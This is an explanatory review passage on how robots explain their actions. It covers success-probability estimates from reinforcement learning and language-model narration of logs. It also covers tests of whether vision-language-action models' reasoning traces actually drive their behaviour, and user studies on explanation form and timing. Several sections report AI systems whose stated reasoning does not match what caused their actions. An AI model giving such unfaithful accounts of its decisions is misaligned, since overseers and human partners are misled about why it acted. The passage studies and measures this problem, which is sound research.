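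Naming objects is the easier part of the problem, since someone can write a dictionary for a few hundred of them. Brandão and colleagues point out that in motion planning, it is hard even to know which of the many collision shapes and constraints a user is unaware of. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may have no separate entry for the camera's miss rate or a blocked corridor, in which case there is nothing to fill in an explanation template with.

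## Explanations from learned policies and language models, and whether they are faithful

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. In many newer robots the policy is a neural network, which multiplies the pixel values of a camera image by millions or billions of numbers called weights to produce a command for the wheels or joints. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the commands match human demonstrations or earn more reward.

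No programmer has named the intermediate results of a learned policy, so an engineer can save every number that led to a puzzling turn and still be unable to explain it to the robot's partner. The explanation has to come from an additional step: an estimate of how likely the action is to succeed, an account that a language model generates afterwards, or a text that the policy generates before it acts. Any of these can omit factors that caused the robot's action.

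### The chance of reaching the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value is the total future reward the robot can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

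A trained robot mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value, so "I went left because left had the highest Q-value" is a faithful explanation, but it is useless to most people. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, give the example of a Q-value of −0.181, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know the robot's reward scheme. They would rather the robot say that going left gives it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

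Cruz and colleagues compare three ways of finding the percentage. In their first test, a simulated humanoid robot has to cross a building of six rooms to reach a table. Each of the four middle rooms has an exit that the robot cannot come back through, so taking one means failure.

The simplest method is to store every step of training and count how often each action led to success. If the robot went left from the first room 250 times and reached the table on 184 of those attempts, the estimated chance of success for going left is 73.6%. The memory required grows with every attempt. Clumsy early attempts also count as much as recent ones, so the estimate can understate what the trained robot would achieve.

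The robot can instead learn the probability alongside the Q-values, in a second table that it updates after each step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current situation and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, and α is the learning rate. The flag φ is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.3 and an action estimated at 50% leads to a step estimated at 80%, the action's estimate rises to 59%. Over many attempts, success at the table raises the estimates for the rooms that lead to it.

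The third method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly:

P ≈ (1 − σ)(½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

R is the reward for finishing, σ is the amount of randomness in the robot's movements, and the software limits results to between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that Q is roughly R × 0.9ⁿ for a goal n steps away, so Q indicates distance, which is not the same as risk. A robot that is certain to reach a goal 20 steps away has a Q-value of about 0.12 and would report a 54% chance of success. At 44 steps it would report zero. The formula cannot convert a negative Q-value such as −0.181, because negative numbers have no logarithm. In a six-room building the goal is never far away, which helps explain why Cruz and colleagues found that both estimates came close to the counted figures.

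Even an accurate percentage may not be the robot's reason. In the second method, the robot uses Q-values to choose an action and probabilities only to explain it. Suppose one route takes ten steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes five steps and succeeds 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. After discounting, the Q-values are about 0.28 and 0.35, so the robot takes the riskier route because it is quicker. If the robot explains that this route has an 80% chance of success, the explanation is correct but unfaithful, because it omits speed, the reason for the choice. A partner who asks about the other route will hear that it has a higher chance of success and be more puzzled.

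A goal probability is therefore more like the scout robot's confidence figure than like a reason. Cruz and colleagues did not yet generate the sentences automatically, and they tried the idea on a real robot with a single user.

### Narration by a language model

Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and have a language model write an account of the robot's logs. Suppose a delivery robot stops halfway down a hospital ward. Its log shows that the camera software detected a person three metres ahead, that the speed fell to zero a second later, and that the battery was at 60%. If a nurse asks why the robot stopped, the language model will probably answer, "I stopped to let someone pass." That may be right, but if the policy stopped the robot because a reflection on the wet floor looked like a step, the log would contain the same three entries and the nurse would get the same answer.

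The quality of the narration depends on what the log records. If a hand-written safety rule stopped the robot and the log names that rule, the language model can faithfully restate the entry in plain words. A log of a neural policy's inputs and outputs doesn't show how the inputs led to the outputs, so the language model has to guess, and it will tend to supply the reason people usually give in such situations. The model can also misread good records, as when the software in Besch and colleagues' robot arm mistook a cabinet's product name for a bag.

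To check whether the narration is faithful, a tester has to change the supposed cause, for example by erasing the person from the camera images and running the policy again. If the policy still stops the robot, the narration was unfaithful. Editing the narration wouldn't test this, because the language model writes it after the robot has stopped. A nurse can't rerun the policy in the middle of a shift, but a manufacturer could do so for a sample of logged incidents.

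### Reasoning traces and the action that follows

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a reasoning trace before they act. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, writes a few sentences before each batch of ten small movements. Told to turn on a stove, it describes where the stove and knob are, then writes that the next step is to turn the knob. Driving models write shorter traces, such as one sentence about slowing down for a pedestrian. Unlike a later narration, this text can influence the movement because it is written first.

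Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o)

Here o is what the robot observes, z is the trace and a is the action. The second factor is the probability that the model writes z when it observes o, and the first is the probability that it then takes action a. Because the first factor depends on o as well as z, the network can still use the camera image when it chooses the action. The equation still holds if the trace has no effect on the action, in which case π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o).

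An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is to notice. Two cars approach a pedestrian, and each car's network generates the trace "slow down for the pedestrian" 95% of the time and "the road is clear" 5% of the time. One network's braking depends on the trace, and the other's depends only on the image.

| | Network that uses the trace | Network that ignores the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes after writing "slow down for the pedestrian" | 98% | 97% |
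| Brakes after writing "the road is clear" | 5% | 97% |
| Trace and action agree overall | 98% | 92% |

A passenger in either car would read a sensible sentence and then feel the car act as described. In the second car, the sentence and the action agree because the pedestrian in the image causes both.

Better performance doesn't show that reasoning is faithful either. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's results, which it can do without being faithful. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that written reasoning helps robot policies only when it is reliable, relevant to the action, and integrated so that it shapes the network's internal representations. A network could benefit in this way if practice in writing about pedestrians taught it to detect them, even if the sentence it wrote had no effect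 on its braking.

Results from language models also give reason for caution. According to *CT-SAFR* (2026), a proposal for verifying robots' reasoning, Chen and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models reported their actual decision process only 25–39% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to VLAs, which researchers have to test directly.

### Intervention and consistency

An intervention test keeps the observation fixed, replaces the trace with another, and checks whether the action changes to match. If someone overwrites "keep to this lane" with "turn right", a faithful policy should plan a right turn. In the example above, if both cars were forced to write "the road is clear", the first would stop braking and the second would continue to brake.

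A consistency test checks whether the trace matches the action that the model produced, without changing anything. It is much easier to run than a test that makes changes, because it needs only a record of what the robot wrote and did.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy, as they define it, always passes a perfect consistency test. But an unfaithful policy can pass too, by producing a fully consistent trace and computing its action without using it. Failing the test therefore counts against faithfulness, though passing doesn't establish it. Their definition is also strict, because it allows the observation to affect the action only through the trace. Few robots could work that way, since a trace such as "turn right" doesn't specify the curve of the road. In practice a trace can at most account for the main choice, such as which way to turn, and the rest has to come from the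 camera.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both kinds of test on driving models. For the intervention test, they edited a model's trace and measured how far its planned path moved. Since a network may react to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the remaining shift with the shift from blanking out the cameras.

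A model called AutoVLA did well on consistency. When its trace committed to going left or right, its path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. In the interventions on the first dataset, however, negating the decision in the trace moved the path less than 1% as much as blanking the cameras did, and rewriting the decision more freely moved it about 8% as much. Deleting the trace moved it 19% as much. AutoVLA evidently needs some text there, but its content has little influence on where the car goes.

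Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Edits that changed the meaning of its trace moved the path 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras, the most consistent response to content among the four models. Yet the path went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. This may be partly due to the measure, which is based on the side where the path ends. Many of Alpamayo's traces describe small sideways nudges, and a path nudged left on a road that bends right can still end on the right.

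Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing the trace did. This suggests that the model's own trace usually repeats what the network has already taken from the cameras. A contradictory trace can change the car's path, but in ordinary driving the car would have taken much the same path without any trace. A person who reads the trace as the reason for the manoeuvre would therefore overestimate its effect.

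Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images, erasing an object named in the trace as a reason, and ran the model again. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text depends on the image, but the paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned about the same path as before.

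A policy can fail an intervention test and still be safe. If someone writes "the road is clear" into the trace while a pedestrian stands in full view, the safest car brakes anyway. But its trace is then a poor guide to its behaviour, and a designer may have to choose how much the trace should control the car's actions.

### Training a policy to match its reasons

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether a driving model's reasoning improves when its driving does. On 200 samples, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, one trained only on annotated demonstrations and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the scene.

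The version with further training was most likely to steer more accurately when its trace was also better. But it often planned a better path when its trace was no better, and sometimes when its trace was worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which is fair for 200 samples divided into several groups. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume better driving comes with better explanations.

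Their driving model writes its trace in three stages: a description of the scene, a justification for a manoeuvre, and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right". They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to find inconsistencies. It checks whether the description fits the camera image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the planned path fits both the decision and the justification.

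These separate checks show where traces go wrong. Before the new training, the decision fitted the justification 95% of the time, but the description fitted the image only 48% of the time, and the path fitted the justification only 43% of the time. Someone who read the text alone would have found its last steps convincing, because most of the mismatches were between the text and either the image or the path.

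Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's verdicts as part of the reward in further training, along with the accuracy of the planned path. They trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training reward | Traces that passed all five checks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, no reinforcement learning | 27.7% |
| Accuracy of the path | 43.4% |
| Match between the model's reasoning and an expert's | 57.5% |
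| Accuracy of the path and Pinocchio's verdicts | 61.4% |

The paper reports these results as faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%. These are percentage-point increases, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%, and they measure consistency. The planned paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the model trained for accuracy alone.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, scored these traces and had also supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio. Some of the gain may therefore reflect Gemini's criteria for consistency. Four people reviewed its verdicts on 100 traces, and it agreed with their majority 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. This agreement makes the 18-point gain hard to dismiss as an artefact, but the four-point gain is much less secure.

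The final test used 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. A model passed if its trace and its path both responded appropriately and for the same reason. The new model passed in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but chance could easily explain the difference. Both models failed in over 90% of scenes, which is more informative than the ratio. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a trace about yielding to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

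### Correcting the trace while the robot is working

If a trace influences the action, correcting a mistaken trace should improve the robot's behaviour. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this on a car and a robot arm. They trained a model to predict from the camera image and the beginning of a trace whether the finished trace would be correct. When it predicts a mistake, their software raises the probability of words that should improve the prediction. The policy itself stays unchanged, so any difference in behaviour must come from the text.

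Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged a trace correct if it described the scene accurately and proposed suitable behaviour. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. The method fixed 76.1% of the incorrect traces but made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. A second AI judge was stricter but found a similar improvement on a smaller sample, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

Some of these corrections changed what the car did. In one scene, it was approaching a junction to turn left. It wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. With a trace that mentioned the arrow, it planned to slow to a stop.

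Karnik and colleagues then let the car drive through 888 clips in a simulator. On 300 hard clips, where the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the path of the real drive, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, a statistically significant reduction of 30.4%. Across all 888 clips, it fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not significant.

The number of clips with a collision fell from 46 to 32 among the hard clips and from 144 to 136 overall, so it must have risen slightly among the other 588, from 98 to 104. The hard clips were also chosen because the uncorrected car did badly on them, and since some of its errors were bad luck, any second attempt would tend to do better. A comparison method that wrote four traces and used the best one weakens this objection somewhat, because it left the collision rate on the same hard clips at 15.33%. There is therefore reasonable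 evidence that better reasoning prevented collisions on difficult drives, but none that it did so on ordinary ones.

The car's braking supports the idea that it was acting on the text. On the hard clips, correction more than doubled statements about braking, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car slowed down more after them. Manalu and colleagues found a poor match between stated and actual direction in the same model, but the two findings are compatible, because a trace may affect a car's speed while having little to do with which side it passes an obstacle on.

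The results for the robot arm were different. Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on simulated household tasks, and it often wrote that it was holding an object when its gripper was empty. Correction raised the share of accurate claims about its grasp from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of suitable choices of action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot completed 78.9% of 1,509 attempts before correction and 78.3% after, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

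The arm rarely did what the uncorrected model said it would. When the model stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. The model may write "grasp the pot" while the arm is still on the way there, so some of the cases with little movement are not real mismatches. The movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain. In another test of 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with the model's own reasoning trace, 89% with a correct one, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. The differences were not significant, and they give no sign that the arm needed accurate reasoning.

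DeepThinkVLA does sometimes act on its trace. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the model instructions that named the wrong objects, in a simulated scene where ten tasks were possible. It succeeded 11.5% of the time. When they replaced its trace with the one it would have written for the right instruction, success rose to 59.3%.

The two results are consistent if the model uses its trace mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, only the corrected trace contained the right goal. In the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction already gave the right goal, and the cameras showed whether the gripper was empty. Faithfulness may therefore vary between the claims in a single trace. "I am going to the stove" could report what is directing the arm, while the next sentence, "I am holding the pot,"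 has no effect on it. A single faithfulness score for the whole model would hide this difference.

### Checking the action against the plan

A robot can leave the text as it is and reject actions that don't match it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their model's plans were usually right and that most failures came from the movements. For example, a robot might plan to pick up the soup and then reach for the cream cheese.

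In their method, the model writes the next part of its plan and then generates up to ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each would end, and a vision-language model checks whether the predicted final image matches the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes this check.

With this check, the robot succeeded 94–97% of the time on familiar tasks. The check helped more when conditions changed. With a new background and camera position, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17% above the next-best method. Wu and colleagues also tested new combinations of learned skills, such as putting soup and butter in a basket after training on each with other objects, and the check improved performance by up to 15%.

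The check also makes the plan affect which action the robot takes. If the plan contained "butter" instead of "soup", the same ten sequences would get different results from the check, and the robot would probably carry out a different one. The designer has made the explanation more faithful by adding a step that depends on the text, even if the text has little effect on the network that generates the movements.

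This works only if at least one of the candidate sequences is good, and the vision-language model can misjudge small contacts between the gripper and an object. The check also doesn't test whether the plan is right, so a robot that has misunderstood its partner will carry out the wrong plan more reliably. The predictions in these experiments were close to perfect because they came from copies of the simulator the robot was working in. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could lead it to approve the wrong movement.

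### Physical robots and human partners

All these tests of traces used recorded driving, simulated driving or simulated manipulation, and none involved a human partner. They measure whether a robot's words match its behaviour, not whether a person would notice a mismatch. A partner may also move objects, interrupt or give new instructions halfway through a task, and any of these could lead to an action that doesn't match the trace before it.

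Research on physical robots has also explored reasoning without words. The model in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) produces a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, before it acts. The paper argues that language is too coarse for controlling movement, since one written step can cover many separate batches of actions. On two real robots, the model raised average success on parts of tasks by 26.3% and 40.4% over π0.5, an established VLA. During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the right actions from the same vectors, which tests whether they contain useful information. But people can't read the vectors, so anyone using them to explain the robot's actions would have to translate them into words and then test whether the translation was faithful.

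## Form, timing and level of detail

A robot can explain the same decision with a diagram or in speech, during the task or afterward, briefly or at length, and unprompted or only when asked. Winikoff's comparison of full and contrastive answers suggests that such choices affect how much people trust a machine. Other experiments have compared pictures with words, early explanations with late ones, and simple announcements with explanations that give reasons. In several of these experiments, the explanations differ in more than one way, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the result.

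### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed robot to open medicine bottles. Safety caps open only when someone presses or pinches them, and a camera doesn't record that force, so people demonstrated the task wearing a glove with force sensors. They gave 64 demonstrations: 29 on a bottle without a lock, 23 on one that opens with a push and a twist, and 12 on one that opens with a pinch and a twist.

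The robot learned two models from these demonstrations. The first is an action grammar, which records the sequences of actions that open bottles, much as the grammar of a language records which word orders make sentences. The second is a touch model, a neural network that converts the forces on the robot's gripper into their equivalent for a human hand and then predicts what a person would do next.

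The robot's planning software looks for the sequence that is most probable when both models are combined. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot has just grasped a cap. The grammar gives "push" a probability of 60% and "pinch" 40%, while the touch model gives them 20% and 70%. Multiplying the figures gives 0.12 for pushing and 0.28 for pinching, so the robot pinches, even though pushing is more probable under the grammar alone.

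The robot made 31 attempts to open each of five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations. It succeeded significantly more often with both models together than with either one alone. Its success rates with the two single models did not differ significantly over the five bottles.

### Live displays and a written summary

Edmonds and colleagues then tested five ways of presenting the robot, with 30 students in each group. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. Another also saw a live diagram of the robot's sequence of actions, and a third saw a live picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth group saw both displays. The last group read a short summary after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

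Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the next one from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| | Trust (0–100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
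|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Action diagram | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Action diagram and touch display | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Both groups shown the action diagram trusted the robot significantly more (p < 0.05) than the group without explanations and the group given the text summary. They also predicted the robot's actions better than the group without explanations. The text summary improved prediction but not trust, and the touch display alone had no significant effect on either.

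People who read the text summary became better at predicting the robot but trusted it no more than people who had no explanation. This is a good reason to treat prediction as a measure of understanding, although Edmonds and colleagues treat it as a second measure of trust.

### How far the bottle experiment can be trusted

The four significant differences in trust have p-values between 0.019 and 0.030. Five groups make ten pairs to compare, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005. None of the differences in trust meets that threshold. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions a correction. Tukey's test, which is less strict, also shows no significant differences in trust when applied to the published means and standard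 deviations.

There is still some evidence of an effect on trust, because a single test across all five groups was significant (p = 0.026). This suggests that the form of explanation mattered, but it doesn't establish which forms were better. The evidence for prediction is stronger, since the action diagram met the corrected significance threshold both with the touch display (p = 0.002) and without it (p = 0.004), although the text summary did not (p = 0.036). The diagram may have had an advantage partly because it familiarised people with the actions they later had to choose from.

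The findings of no effect are also weak. With 30 people in a group and ratings this varied, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The touch display raised trust by four points, which could be a small real effect or chance. Trust did not differ significantly between the touch display and the action diagram, so the experiment does not establish that the diagram is better. Edmonds and colleagues also excluded 13 of their 163 recruits for failing a test of whether they understood the touch display. The results therefore describe only people who could read it, and a manufacturer could not exclude customers who can't.

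The written explanation differed from the diagram in timing and detail as well as medium, since it appeared after the video and mentioned only the main actions. The researchers also wrote it themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show that written explanations fail to earn trust. A fairer test would present the same information at the same time in words and in pictures.

Participants in the experiment didn't work with the robot and lost nothing if they trusted it too much. Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the extra ten points of trust came from the display rather than from better evidence of its ability. Whether 72 or 82 was the better rating depends on how often the robot opens that bottle, and participants had seen only two attempts.

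### The display that won trust and the model that opened the bottle

Edmonds and colleagues note a mismatch between trust and performance. On the hardest bottle, which had a pinch lock, the touch model alone did better than the grammar alone, because the robot needed information about force to pinch the cap correctly. The grammar did slightly better on the bottle without a lock. Yet the display based on the grammar raised trust, while the one based on touch did not.

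A designer who kept only the display that people trusted could therefore leave out the reason for the robot's most important decision. In the example above, the action diagram would show the robot choosing to pinch, but not the forces that outweighed the grammar's preference for pushing. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that people found the touch display tedious, while the diagram made them feel that the robot was deciding rationally. If so, the diagram might make a robot seem rational even when its decisions were poor.

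The mismatch is only a pattern in the averages, since the two displays did not differ significantly in trust, nor did the two models differ significantly across all the bottles. Whatever this experiment shows, the part of a robot that is easiest to follow may not be the part that determines what it does. Edmonds and colleagues recommend building robots from both kinds of component, one chosen for performance and the other for the trust it earns.

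### Short or detailed, constant or occasional

Nair, Rossi and Rossi varied the length and timing of explanations separately in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*. Participants watched videos of robots moving and folding clothes, with either short captions ("Folding the cloth") or more detailed ones ("Taking one end of the cloth to fold"). The captions accompanied every action or appeared only when something changed, such as a folded cloth coming undone. A fifth group saw no captions. Participants then arranged clips from each video in the right order and answered questions about the robot's intention. The two tasks gave a combined score from 0 to 8 for how easily participants could tell what the robot was doing.

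| Captions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short, for every action | 7.19 |
| Detailed, only when something changed | 6.73 |
| None | 6.63 |
| Short, only when something changed | 5.95 |
| Detailed, for every action | 5.75 |

None of the differences was significant, although the paper's abstract suggests that a short explanation is enough. After exclusions, the groups had between 6 and 21 people. The statistical tests described in the paper compare one video with another, so they don't show which captions worked best. The captions also describe what the robot is doing but not why, so even a clear result would apply mainly to announcements. The averages suggest that constant detail might make a robot harder to follow than silence, which is still worth testing.

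There is better evidence about what people say they prefer. According to Nair and colleagues, an earlier study by Han, Phillips and Yanco asked 366 people how a robot should explain itself and found that they favoured concise summaries with only a few follow-up questions.

The right amount may depend on what the person can already see. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot that leads people along a corridor like a guide dog. Every few seconds, a language model turned data from the robot's camera, and in some versions its route planner, into a short spoken comment such as "Chair on left, moving right". Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each made six trips and tried three versions of the system:

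| Version | Content | Interval between comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacles | 3 seconds |
| 2 | Obstacles and the planned route | 3 seconds |
| 3 | Obstacles over a longer period and the planned route | 2 seconds |

Version 2 received the highest ratings. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with its explanations was 3.74, compared with 3.30 for version 1 and 3.26 for version 3. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference between versions 2 and 3 was significant (p = 0.038). Trust averaged 3.81 for version 2 and 3.49 for version 3, but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.063). Version 3 spoke more often and used a longer record of obstacles, so either change could have caused its lower ratings, though sighted participants did complain about how often it spoke.

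The two blind or visually impaired participants reported no such overload. They liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and again when it was close. One of them found exact distances hard to picture and preferred words such as "near", while some sighted participants wanted numbers. Two people are too few to establish a general difference, but they are the participants most like the robot's intended users. A designer who relied on the averages would mostly be following the preferences of sighted people.

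Young and colleagues also found a very strong correlation between satisfaction and trust (r = 0.949) and concluded that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. They adapted their trust questions from Schaefer's scale, which covers communication as well as reliability, so the two questionnaires partly measured the same thing. Participants who enjoyed the walk might also have rated both satisfaction and trust highly.

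Versions 2 and 3 sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Noticing a mismatch made one participant less satisfied. But both visually impaired participants said the robot's definite way of speaking made them comfortable, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Adding the planned route made the explanations more useful, but it also gave the robot more opportunities to make false statements in a confident tone.

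### Announcing an action and giving the reason

A robot can explain an action before taking it, without being asked. The master's thesis *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020) calls this a proactive explanation and distinguishes two types. A "what" explanation announces the next action, and a "why" explanation adds the reason.

In Zhu's experiment, participants played a game at a screen that required resources of four colours. A small wheeled robot behind them collected one colour at a time by turning to face a block of that colour. In one session the robot said nothing. In another it announced each change, for example "I am going to collect red resources." In the third it added that the player was running low on red and seemed likely to need a lot of it. This reason matched how the robot made its choice, because its software picked the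 colour with the lowest ratio of stock to need.

Of 32 participants, 21 provided usable data. Average trust was 6.68 when the robot was silent, 7.52 when it announced its actions and 7.84 when it also gave reasons. Zhu compared the sessions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if two conditions differ than if they don't. A factor between one third and three is usually too weak to support a conclusion. The factors were 7.8 and 42.2 for silence against the two types of explanation, but only 1.26 for one type against the other. It is therefore unclear whether giving reasons increased trust more than announcing actions alone.

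Even the gain over silence may partly reflect what the questionnaire asked about. Zhu used 14 items from Schaefer's scale, three of them about communication. A four-point rise on each of those three items alone would raise the average by 0.86, slightly more than the whole gain from the announcements.

Zhu also used video recordings of 17 participants to measure how much of the session they spent turning round to check the robot. The average was 4.2% when the robot was silent, 3.3% when it announced its actions and 2.5% when it gave reasons. Less checking can be a sign of trust, but a player who has just heard "red" also doesn't need to turn round to see which colour the robot is facing.

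The robot never waited for a question in this experiment, so the results don't show whether unasked explanations are better than those on request. A player facing the screen could not see the robot change colour and so would not have known when to ask. Explanations on request suit a partner who can see the robot and notice when something is odd. They also avoid needless interruptions, because a robot that speaks unasked interrupts its partner each time, even when its behaviour is obvious.

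### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

When a robot fails, its partner usually needs to know what to fix. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of communicating this. A mobile robot had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray to complete a kit of gearbox parts. An experimenter made it fail by emptying the screw bin, moving the bin or putting the tray out of reach.

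The simplest version of the robot said only that it could not complete its task. The reactive version named the step that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." The proactive version stopped before the step that would have failed and named the cause, such as an empty bin.

The robot's program was a behaviour tree, which divides a goal into smaller goals and actions. For the proactive version, the researchers added checks on the assumptions behind each action, such as the screw still being where the camera located it. When an assumption fails, the check stops the robot and supplies the explanation, so the explanation faithfully states why the robot stopped. But the researchers inserted the checks by hand, so this method cannot explain failures that nobody anticipated.

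The study analysed data from 186 people, who each watched three videos. Each video showed a different failure and a different version of the robot. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 for the simplest version, 4.08 for the reactive one and 4.47 for the proactive one. All the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants also chose the cause of the failure from a list, and the table shows the share who chose correctly.

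| Cause of failure | Simplest | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive explanations clearly helped people diagnose the problem, but the reactive ones helped much less than people believed. Participants' average rating of how much the explanation helped them understand the failure rose from 2.41 for the simplest version to 4.85 for the reactive one. The share of correct diagnoses rose only from 39% to 45%, averaged over the three failures.

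A true explanation can mislead. When the bin was empty and the reactive robot said that it had been unable to detect a screw, 52% of participants concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see. A co-worker who believed this might adjust the camera when the robot needed more screws.

LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive explanations, but their experiment can't separate timing from content, because the proactive robot both spoke earlier and named the cause of the failure. One of their results suggests that content affected even ratings of timing. The simplest robot and the reactive robot spoke at the same point, after the failure, yet people were more likely to say that the reactive robot had explained itself at an appropriate time. Isolating timing would require one robot that names the cause only after failing and another that warns early without naming a cause.

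### What people want to ask

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the robot would explain. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) instead asked 100 people what they would want to ask a household robot. Participants watched short videos of robots doing tasks such as cooking and folding laundry, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote 1,893 usable questions, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories.

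Only 9.8% of the questions were "why" questions, such as "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" Another 5.4% were about how the robot had made a decision. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Questions about its abilities made up 12.6%, and those about how well the task had gone made up 10.7%.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it made sure it was acting correctly, rated highest, at 4.01. "Why" questions rated second lowest, at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's beliefs and feelings.

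Reasons may still be important. The gap between 4.01 and 3.58 is modest, and most of the robots in the videos behaved as expected. People have less cause to ask why a robot is folding a shirt than why it has driven past the shirt and stopped in the hall. Wachowiak and colleagues included few failures and suggest adding more in future work. They also note that people who live with a robot may eventually ask about departures from its normal behaviour.

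The results suggest that a robot needs more than a record of its past decisions. To say what it would do if a plate slipped, it needs a way to predict its own behaviour in a situation that hasn't occurred.

The questions also varied with people's experience of robots. Those with little experience devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of the task, compared with 15.7% among the more experienced, who asked more about potential problems. Task details accounted for 36% of questions after a written report but only 16% after a video. Someone who comes home to a finished job may therefore want more detail about what happened than someone who watched the robot work.

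### The European Union's rules on machinery

European Union law may limit manufacturers' choice of what their robots explain. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design of machinery sold or used in the Union, and lists the mandatory ones in Annex III. The annex's section on ergonomics appears to cover machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve. Where relevant, such a machine would have to communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. The rules appear to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers would need to confirm the wording in Annex III and the date in the final article before relying on either.

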